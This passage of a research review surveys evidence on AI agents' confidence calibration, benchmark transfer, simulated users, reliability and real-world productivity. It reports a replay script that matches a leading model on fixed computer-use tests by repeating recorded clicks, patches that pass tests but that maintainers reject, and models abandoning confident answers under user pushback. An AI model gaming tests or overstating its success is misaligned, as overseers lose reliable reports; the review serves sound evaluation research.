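Pooling all the steps gave an ECE of 0.125, which hid this drift. A standard correction fitted to the pooled steps reduced the ECE to 0.028 but left the overconfidence in the late steps almost unchanged. A developer who checked only the pooled ECE could therefore believe the problem was solved while the agent was still overconfident when it most needed to stop or ask for help.

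Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on more of the same questions, 72% against 66%, but its calibration was worse, with a pooled ECE of 0.248. It was overconfident at every step, by about 25 points early on. It completed most of the tasks, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Lin and colleagues ran a longer test, of up to 50 steps, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They compared the agents' forecasts with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

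| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 51% | 32% |
| Confidence minus success rate, steps 1–10 | -12 points | +30 points |
| Confidence minus success rate, steps 41–50 | +42 points | +83 points |
| AUROC of the agent's forecast | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| AUROC of the step count alone | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Successful attempts usually finish early, so an attempt still running at step 41 will probably fail. The agents' forecasts did not reflect this. Llama's average forecast must have risen from roughly 60% in the first ten steps to at least 83% in the last ten, even though the attempts still running were much less likely to succeed. Llama's AUROC of 0.29 means its higher forecasts tended to go with failure, so it would be better to ignore them.

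Correcting Llama's forecasts left them almost perfectly calibrated (ECE below 0.001), but only by making them nearly constant. Their AUROC was 0.50, so they were useless for deciding which attempts to stop.

On the short question-answering task, Gemini's stated confidence separated successes from failures better than the number of steps did, though it was much worse calibrated. For Qwen2.5-32B, the comparison was inconclusive. Only small models did the 50-step tasks, so the results may not apply to leading agents. However, Barkan and colleagues found rising overconfidence in Claude models, which is consistent with those results.

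The household agents also stated their confidence in each action. This confidence was too low on average at each of the 50 steps, even late in the task, when their forecasts for the whole task were far too high. Checking one kind would therefore have given a misleading picture of the other.

The agents could still be confident in individual actions that were wrong. When they made their first error, their average confidence in that action was about 85%. In roughly 60% of attempts with an error, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the error. But only 10% of Qwen's attempts with an error and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the damage, which can leave an agent too few to finish the task.

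### Whether actions follow stated confidence

Pranav Aggarwal, an independent researcher, tested whether agents decline to answer questions that nobody can answer. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026), 12 models advised a client on whether a share would close higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. They could give a probability, run a web search that covered only the past, or tell the client the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal gave them more and more market data on the same 40 cases and counted any probability they gave as a commitment.

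| What the model saw | Share that committed to an answer |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of technical indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The models' probabilities hardly changed. On average, they were 4.7 points from 50% with the question alone and 7.7 points from 50% with the full panel. But the models gave clients a forecast eight times as often, an increase that someone monitoring only the probabilities would have missed.

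Several controls help to explain the result:

- **Invented data.** In a separate test on 24 events, models committed in 24.5% of cases with a thin panel, 37.6% with a full real one and 36.8% when every number in the full panel came from the wrong date. The appearance of the data mattered more than its truth.
- **Answerable questions.** In tests on other subjects, models also had to answer questions that the panel settled, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value. They never declined these and were 99.9% accurate, so they could read the panels.
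- **Judging first.** When the models had to say whether a question was answerable before choosing what to do, commitment with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of similar length to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%. After calling a question unanswerable, models committed just 0.4% of the time.

The headline figure overstates how serious the failure was. Only about one in seven of the commitments with the full panel was 15 or more points away from 50%. Telling a client that a share has a 55% chance of rising is not reckless, especially when the prompt allows a best guess. The effect also depended on wording, and in pilot runs it disappeared when the prompt included a note that 50 meant a coin flip or allowed "unknowable" as an answer.

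The probabilities weren't well calibrated either, despite the paper's title. Their Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.250 from always saying 50%. So although the experiment shows that the decision to answer can change while stated confidence stays about the same, it doesn't show that well-calibrated agents act badly.

Three Claude models accounted for most of the effect of the invented data. Sonnet 5 committed in 4% of cases with a thin panel, 63% with a full panel of real data, and 71% when the technical indicators came from the wrong date. Three other models nearly always committed and four never did, although one of the four mostly produced output the scoring program could not read.

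A model's behaviour in one test did not predict its behaviour in another. With the full real panel, Claude Haiku 4.5 committed in 46% of cases in the invented-data test but in none of the cases about cryptocurrency, sport and weather. Claude Opus 4.8 committed in 13% of cases in the first test and 86% in the second. Aggarwal acknowledges that the weather panels contained a genuine rain forecast, so a model that gave a probability may have been right to do so.

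Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found mismatches between confidence and action in seven models, the strongest being Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first measured each model's confidence on fixed questions, then tested its behaviour in three settings:

- **Betting.** The model saw the market's odds on a future event and had to bet in line with its beliefs. No model bet on the side its own confidence favoured more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. Learning from the market's odds could justify a smaller bet, but not a bet on the opposite side.
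- **Searching.** The model could use a reliable search tool if it was unsure of a trivia answer. Most models searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but for some there was almost no relationship.
- **Facing a challenge.** The user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models sometimes gave up answers they were confident in and kept ones they doubted.

Barkan and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about decisions. They offered models a series of contracts for small programming tasks. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the models could complete about half the tasks. The models overestimated their chances of success, but their choices were roughly rational given the estimates they stated. After some failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the contracts and made a profit. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and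 roughly broke even.

The studies may disagree because they asked for confidence in different ways. Barkan and colleagues asked for an estimate and a decision on the same contract, so a model could base one on the other. Pal and colleagues asked for confidence separately, and the model did not see its earlier estimate when it acted. Aggarwal made models judge the question first, and the result fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, developers could improve agents' decisions simply by asking for an estimate immediately before each important action.

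A model may still not act on its own confidence estimate. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models mostly kept answering even when wrong answers carried a heavy penalty. They would have done much better if a simple rule had withheld the answers for which they stated low confidence.

### The missing comparison

Pal and colleagues came closest to testing whether calibration on questions predicts how a model acts. They correlated each model's calibration with how consistently its actions followed its confidence. The average rank correlation was 0.17, compared with 0.51 for accuracy on the task. Both figures are imprecise because they come from at most seven models, but there is no sign that calibration was the better predictor.

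That comparison does not include whether the agent's confidence matched its success. No published study seems to have tested this section's question directly by correlating models' calibration errors on questions with their calibration errors as agents.

Barkan and colleagues tested several models on both 1,140 short programming tasks and the longer tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On the short tasks, more capable Claude models were less overconfident. Despite this improvement, every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident while working on the long tasks.

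A proper test would use the same wording to ask for confidence in both settings and match the questions and agent tasks for difficulty. It would also need many models, since a correlation of 0.5 among ten models is compatible with true values from about -0.2 to 0.9. It should measure discrimination separately, because Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' calibration can improve while their discrimination does not.

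### Improving agents' confidence

Poor calibration is often easy to correct once a developer has records of an agent's successes and failures. Kaddour and colleagues reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude by having the copy of the model that reviewed the work look for bugs, which roughly doubled the cost of each review. For GPT, this lowered the estimates for good and bad work almost equally. A simple statistical correction of GPT's ordinary estimates did better, with an ECE of 0.01. Neither method made GPT better at telling good work from bad. For Claude and Gemini, looking for bugs lowered estimates more for bad work than for good, which would make the two easier to tell apart, but the difference could be due to chance.

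*Agentic Confidence Calibration* estimates an agent's probability of success from its trajectory. The method uses a simple regression on 48 features calculated from the probabilities of the words the agent produced, including how these probabilities changed between steps and how much they varied within each step. This table compares the method's best version with the agents' stated confidence.

| Questions | ECE: stated confidence | ECE: trajectory method | AUROC: stated confidence | AUROC: trajectory method |
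|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Calibration improved most on Humanity's Last Exam, where discrimination hardly changed. The agents failed most of those questions, so predicting failure more often could account for much of the gain.

A version trained on several benchmarks also had the lowest ECE on GAIA, a set of research tasks that it had not seen. This suggests that some of what it learned carries over to new tasks. But the other seven benchmarks were ordinary question sets that agents answered with tools. The method also needs access to word probabilities, and in these tests it needed a finished trajectory, by which point it is too late to stop a harmful action.

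Another approach is to train the agent to give better estimates while it works. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), an agent stated at each step a probability $c$ that it would complete the task. When the attempt ended, it received a reward of $1-(c-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is $p$, the average reward is

$$1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2,$$

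which is highest when $c=p$. With a true chance of 30%, for example, the agent earns 0.79 on average by stating 30% and 0.43 by stating 90%.

This training reduced the ECE of a small model on live household tasks from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering its success rate. It also improved discrimination in the first few steps, raising AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10. The agent mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and still had difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

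Hathidara also trained the agent on recorded attempts in three environments. AUROC rose from close to chance to between 0.68 and 0.85, but in two of the environments a predictor that used only step count and output length did at least as well. After Hathidara controlled for those two quantities, AUROC was still between 0.63 and 0.81, compared with about 0.5 before training, so the agent had learned more than the rule that long attempts usually fail.

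Training can also improve calibration in conversations. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a small additional network to estimate confidence from a model's internal activity at every turn. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, this reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) measured after a user's challenge from 26% to 2%.

Improvements from training can depend on the response format. Aggarwal trained a small model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers, to decline unanswerable questions. After training, it committed to an answer on none of the 40 original market cases. But when a different response format left no room for reasoning, the trained models became worse at answerable questions. They stated 84% confidence on average but were right 57% of the time. A developer who had tested only the original format would have missed this problem.

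Corrections based on some agents may also fail for others. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examines a program that predicts whether an agent will succeed while the agent is still working, so that testers can stop early once the outcome is clear. Cao used ten agents on SWE-bench Verified and applied the program to each one after training it on the trajectories of the other nine.

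The errors were similar for most of the unfamiliar agents, but two stood out. The program's confidence was about 14 points too high when it predicted success for GPT-5 mini, and 11 points too high when it predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6. These errors persisted when Cao changed the training agents, the tasks and the threshold for stopping. On a second benchmark, the program never became confident enough to predict success for GPT-5 mini, and the error for Claude did not meet Cao's criterion for persistence. An average over many agents could hide such errors, so a developer would need to check the program on each new agent before relying on it.

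## Whether success on one agent test carries over to another

If exam questions are an unreliable guide to how agents behave, agents can instead be tested on tasks that require action. But a score on one of these agentic benchmarks may not predict how an agent will do on other tasks. The benchmark may have too few tasks to rank agents, always start from the same state, or use simulated customers who behave unlike real ones. A single score can also hide erratic behavior.

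### A competition with hidden tasks

In late 2025, 149 teams registered for a competition to build agents for industrial maintenance, with tasks such as diagnosing faults in cooling equipment and writing work orders. Competitors could see their scores on 11 public tasks. The organisers later ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden tasks about types of equipment the public tasks did not cover. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compares the two sets of scores.

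Every entry used the same model, Llama 3 70B. Teams could change how the agent turned a request into a plan in the planning track, and how it carried out a plan in the execution track. Most of the 149 registered teams never produced a working entry, so the comparison covers far fewer teams.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries with both scores | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.5% |
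| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.1% |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | -0.13 |

Planning scores fell by 11 points on average, though the ranking of teams partly carried over. The execution ranking did not carry over at all, even though the average score barely fell. The public leader dropped from 72.7% to 45.5%, while two teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%.

The execution result is only suggestive. With 13 entries, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of about -0.64 to 0.45 for the true correlation. The scores were also very coarse, since each task was worth 9 points and the 13 entries had only five different public scores. On a set of 11 such tasks, an agent with a 55% success rate has a standard error of about 15 points, so the leader's fall of three tasks is not remarkable.

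The entries may also have differed too little for any ranking to last. They shared a model and a planner, and most of those whose code was available used variants of one idea, which was to catch bad intermediate results and redirect them. Suppose that the entries' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points. Even if skill carried over perfectly, the expected correlation between two sets of 11 tasks would be only about

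$$\frac{10^2}{10^2+15^2} \approx 0.31.$$

A correlation near zero could therefore arise because skills don't transfer or because the teams hardly differed in skill. Either way, the public ranking didn't help in choosing an execution entry.

The public planning scores also did little to distinguish the leading entries. One entry made only cosmetic changes to the organisers' template and still tied for the top score of 72.7%. Others used prompts about ten times as long and scored no higher. On the hidden tasks, three of the leading entries scored 45%, 55% and 64%. The public scores had not shown these differences, which may be real or due to chance. The overall winner also depended on how the organisers combined the scores. The official winner came first in only 44% of 80 alternative weightings.

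### Agreement between agentic benchmarks

Comparisons between whole benchmarks avoid some of these problems because they usually involve more tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* reports that a project called Exgentic compared agents on six very different benchmarks and found rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between them. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a buyer who used one benchmark to choose between two agents would pick the agent that does worse on the other about 17% of the time at a correlation of 0.85 and 39% at 0.32, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

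Rankings partly transfer from one agent test to another, but agentic benchmarks do not necessarily agree with one another more than other benchmarks do. Zhu's average correlation of 0.79 came mostly from benchmarks without agents, though the comparison is rough because the range of models differed.

The Exgentic researchers conclude that agents are optimised for particular kinds of tasks rather than able to generalise robustly. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes that benchmark designers measure this directly, by checking whether a ranking survives three changes of increasing severity:

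- new tasks of the same kind;
- tasks from another part of the field, such as hydraulic pumps instead of chillers;
- the same tasks with reworded requests, renamed equipment or irrelevant details.

The paper argues that rankings transfer too poorly to guide deployment, and one of its conditions for that claim is that at least two of the three correlations fall below 0.85. It counts the execution result of -0.13 as partial support, which is hard to reconcile with its warning that the result is only suggestive. The planning result is better evidence, although its confidence interval reaches the 0.85 threshold.

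### Repeating recorded actions without looking

A high score may fail to carry over because the agent has learned the particular test. Many tests of agents that operate computers reset to exactly the same state before every attempt, with the same files, windows and buttons in the same places. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) exploited this by recording a leading model's clicks and keystrokes on each task it completed. Their agent was a script of about one megabyte that replayed these actions without using any information from the screen.

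| Test | Leading model | Replay script |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (phone apps) | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld (phone apps, varied on each attempt) | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The script can beat the model it copies because it needs the model to succeed only once. If the model completes task $i$ with probability $p_i$ and makes $k$ recorded attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p_i)^k$. In an environment that always responds in the same way, the recording then works every time, so the script's expected score over $N$ tasks is

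$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

A model that completes every task half the time scores 50%, but after four recorded attempts the script would score 94%. This is the same formula as pass@k, a common measure that counts a task as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds. D'Oro and colleagues argue that pass@k is unsuitable for agents that operate software, because a failed attempt changes the state of the application. A customer's wrong bookings, for example, can't be discarded like bad drafts of a function.

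The script fails on DigiWorld, a benchmark designed by D'Oro and colleagues, because the content, visual theme and opening screen change between attempts. DigiWorld has 15 apps and more than 3.2 million verified combinations of tasks and settings.

The experiment shows that a test in a fixed environment cannot distinguish an agent that understands the screen from one that knows the sequence of clicks. Developers who train agents repeatedly in such an environment could raise the score without improving the agents' work anywhere else. The experiment does not show that the leading model had memorised OSWorld, because the script had recordings of the test tasks, which an honest agent would not have. The model's lower score on DigiWorld also does not show that variation reduced its performance, since the two tests use different tasks.

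### Simulated customers and human ones

An agent's score on τ-bench depends partly on which language model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the benchmark's 115 retail tasks and changed only the customer model. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That 9-point range is wider than the 6-point range among eight leading models on SWE-bench Verified in early 2026.

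Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. The average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, which is fairly close, but simulation underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. On the hardest tasks, the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

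Part of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably due to luck, since an agent can fail five times in a row on a task it sometimes completes. If all true success rates were equally likely beforehand, tasks with no successes in five attempts would have a true success rate of 14% on average. This kind of luck explains little of the gap on the moderate tasks, where the same calculation gives 57% rather than 60%. But there were only three tasks at each level, so one unusual task could have had a large effect.

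Simulated customers also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White Americans who mostly used Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who mostly used African American Vernacular English. This difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were small and not statistically significant.

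The reasons for failure also differed between simulated and human customers. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of failures with simulated customers but only 24% with people. Most failures with people came from the customer, who might misunderstand the task or follow only part of it. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes and could miss the need to help confused customers.

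A larger study supports the concern but suggests a smaller effect on success rates. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave too much information at once and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this "easy mode" inflates success rates.

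With tasks sorted by difficulty, the average gap between success rates with simulated and human customers was about 10 points when GPT-4o simulated the customer, 17 for GPT-5.1 and 22 for a small model trained to sound human. Separate groups of people also differed by about 8 points on the same measure, so the best simulators came close to reproducing how often people succeed, even though they did not talk like people. More capable models were not reliably better at reproducing human success rates.

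Simulated customers were less useful for judging the quality of service, because they rated agents more favourably than people did. τ-bench's pass-or-fail score, which depends on whether the agent leaves the database in the right state, was also largely unrelated to how people rated the interaction.

Both studies kept the agent fixed, so they show that simulation can distort an agent's level of success, but not that it changes how agents rank. If easy customers helped all agents equally, the ranking would stay the same.

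### Accuracy and reliability in 15 models

Even on the same task, one success does not guarantee another. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on 165 research tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times, with as little randomness in its replies as the model allowed. There were also runs with three kinds of disturbance:

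- five rewordings of each request, in the style of a hurried user who makes typos and abbreviates;
- simulated faults, such as timeouts, in 20% of tool calls;
- changes of format, such as renamed fields and different ways of writing dates.

After each task, the agent stated its confidence, and GPT-4o checked the transcript for broken rules.

To measure consistency, Rabanser and colleagues take the share of attempts $\hat p_t$ in which the agent completed task $t$ and average over the $T$ tasks:

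$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2.$$

Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of attempts. One always completes the same three tasks out of five and fails the other two, so its consistency is 1. The other completes each task in three of five attempts, so its consistency is 0.04. Robustness is accuracy under a disturbance divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and a score based on the agent's confidence (1 minus the Brier score). Rule violations are reported separately so that rare disasters aren't hidden by good averages.

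Over about two years of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The choice of measures is unlikely to have caused this gap. Consistency rises automatically as accuracy approaches 100%, and the Brier score also tends to improve, so these measures should, if anything, have made the newer models look more reliable.

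Consistency was low for all the models. They tended to take the same types of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

Most agents coped well with faults and changes of format, but the faults were milder than they sound. In the study's pseudocode, the software that creates a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third, so only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent. The high scores show that agents can handle occasional errors, but not that they can work with a system that keeps failing.

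Rewording reduced accuracy more, by an amount that depended on the benchmark. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has few valid actions to choose from, so it usually still chooses the right one, whereas a research agent that misreads a question may pursue the wrong search for many steps. A robustness score from one benchmark may therefore be a poor predictor of robustness on another.

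Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. Even on τ-bench, most agents' confidence remained almost useless for deciding which results to accept, and it was modestly useful only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

The newest models also broke far fewer rules, so at least one kind of reliability has improved along with capability. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and serious violations were rare. But 26 tasks with five attempts each give only 130 runs per model, so if an agent did something disastrous in 1% of runs, there would be a 27% chance of seeing no case.

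An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so one could object that separate tests of reliability are unnecessary. Rabanser and colleagues reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. The objection is stronger for tests that agents have nearly mastered, because an agent that rarely fails can't be very inconsistent.

### Faulty answer keys

Some apparent unreliability comes from errors in the benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy was much higher on this corrected set than on the full set, and calibration improved more than any other reliability measure. An agent that completes a task correctly and reports high confidence will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

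Removing the faulty tasks did not reliably improve consistency or robustness. Bad answer keys can therefore explain part of the overconfidence that earlier studies found on this benchmark, but not the agents' tendency to succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

Faulty scoring can also inflate agents' results. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an examination of ten popular agentic benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline tasks, presumably because the policy often requires the agent to refuse a request, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one.

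### Differences among agents that score near 100%

Developers usually replace a benchmark with a harder one once the leading agents approach a perfect score. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what can still be learned from CORE-Bench, an almost-solved benchmark in which an agent receives the code and data from a published paper and has to reproduce particular results. The logs of strong agents revealed errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as a file that already contained the answer. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to run into these flaws. After Nadgir and colleagues corrected the benchmark, leaving 39 tasks, the best agents still scored between 97% and 100%.

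Accuracy depended heavily on the scaffold. The table gives results for three models, each with its own developer's scaffold and two others.

| Model | Developer's scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 82.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 84.6% | 51.3% |

CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Claude Opus 4.6 and by far the worst for GPT-5.4. Some reasoning settings also varied, but GPT-5.4 had the same setting in CORE-Agent and in its developer's scaffold. A model's score with one scaffold may therefore not apply when a company puts the model into its own software.

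Claude Opus 4.5 had the same accuracy in OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Two agents that each failed at random on 18% of tasks would differ on about 11 or 12, so this difference alone does not show that the scaffolds have different weaknesses. The types of failure are better evidence that they do. Across the three models, over half of CORE-Agent's failures came from calculating the wrong quantity, while most of OpenCode's came from running out of time or failing to install required software.

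GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting both reached 97.4% accuracy, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less.

Nadgir and colleagues ran five of the OpenAI agents another five times each, which costs more but makes it possible to measure reliability. The more accurate agents were also more consistent, which fits the objection to separate reliability tests, although five agents are too few to establish a pattern. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but stated an average confidence of only 32%, and none was clearly better than chance at telling its successes from its failures. Their confidence fell when commands returned errors, even though the number of errors was unrelated to success.

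In Kaddour and colleagues' tests of software repair, by contrast, GPT-5.2 Codex was badly overconfident. The models and the methods of asking for confidence were not identical, but lowering confidence to correct for the software repair results would have made these agents even more underconfident. Calibration may transfer no better from one agentic benchmark to another than from answering questions to taking actions.

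To test whether accuracy carried over, Nadgir and colleagues built 19 similar tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics. Twelve agents, all using OpenAI's scaffold, averaged 94% on the corrected benchmark and 91% on the new tasks. The researchers had removed some faulty new tasks after examining the agents' failures, which may have raised the scores slightly. Still, the agents' high accuracy carried over to other disciplines.

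The ranking of the twelve agents did not carry over to the new tasks. Their published scores on the two sets have a rank correlation of only 0.07. This is unsurprising, because eight of the agents were versions of GPT-5.4 with different settings, and one extra failure on the new tasks lowers an agent's score by 5 points. A buyer could expect any of these agents to do well on similar work in a new field, but could not use the benchmark to choose the best one.

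Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 20 papers from outside the benchmark. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce a result from each paper, either alone or with an agent based on GPT-5.4. Sessions without the agent lasted about twice as long. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did the whole job after a person started it. The papers had no independently verified answers, so the experiment measured how much time the agent saved but not how often its results were correct.

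## Observation of agents in real use

Almost all the evidence so far comes from tasks that somebody designed and scored. In real work, people judge an agent by whether its code goes into the product, its trades make money or its shop stays in business. Buyers care most about these outcomes, but there is usually no controlled comparison, so it can be hard to tell whether a result came from the model, the scaffold, the people involved or luck.

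### Patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified counts a patch (a set of code changes) as correct if the patched program passes a set of automated tests. In a real open-source project, a maintainer also reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the official version. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, review 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch, and they accepted it or requested changes as they would in their normal work.

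Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The models scored 35 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests before this correction, and 24 points lower after it. Even with the correction, about half of the patches that had passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge.

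Some rejected patches were only untidy or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed real errors too.

METR also estimated how long a task each model could complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need for it.

| Model | Judged by automatic tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
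| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranked second on the tests but tied for last with the maintainers, who often objected to the quality of its code. The order in the right-hand column is uncertain because most of the tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate. METR considers only the difference in level well established. It also found weak evidence that scores improved more slowly with maintainers than with tests. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, that difference was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

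The agents had one attempt at each task, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompts or a round of feedback would fix many of the rejected patches, and does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would have made the human baseline too high. But METR favoured the agents by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a common reason to reject a patch.

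SWE-bench Verified is an agentic benchmark, but its scores overestimate how much of an agent's work a project would accept. A static test that predicted those scores perfectly would overestimate it too.

### Programmers with and without AI

An agent that can complete a task alone does not necessarily save an expert time. In early 2025, leading models could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) measured how much AI tools helped 16 experienced programmers. The programmers chose 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

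Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that even afterwards they believed it had sped them up by 20%. Without random assignment, the obvious evidence would have been the programmers' own impressions, which were wrong about the direction of the effect.

The trial shows that a model can complete about half of a set of realistic tasks by itself and still slow down people who know their code well. It did not compare models, so it doesn't show whether a model with a higher benchmark score would have helped more.

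METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. This time, those ten took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new programmers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR thinks both results probably underestimate the benefit.

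The reason is that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Suppose AI halves the time for 40 of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60. The true saving is 20%. If programmers withhold half of the 40 tasks, the measured saving is 12.5%.

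METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people. Participants who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. The 19% slowdown is therefore good evidence about the tools of early 2025, but not about current agents. METR believes that AI tools improved programmers' speed more by early 2026 than in the first trial, although it can't tell from its data how much more.

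Without random assignment, researchers have to guess what people would have done without AI. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long programmers' recent output would have taken without AI. It warns that the result is an upper limit on the time saved, since people without AI would have built less or built something different. In a METR (2026) survey, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers' estimates in the first trial had been.

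The most extreme estimates come from Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model. They said that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which studied the company's internal data in autumn 2026, considered this very weak evidence. The employees had put little effort into answering informal polls, and an individual's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR estimated from benchmark scores that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but noted that the benchmarks cover easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real progress.

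### Fifty days of trading

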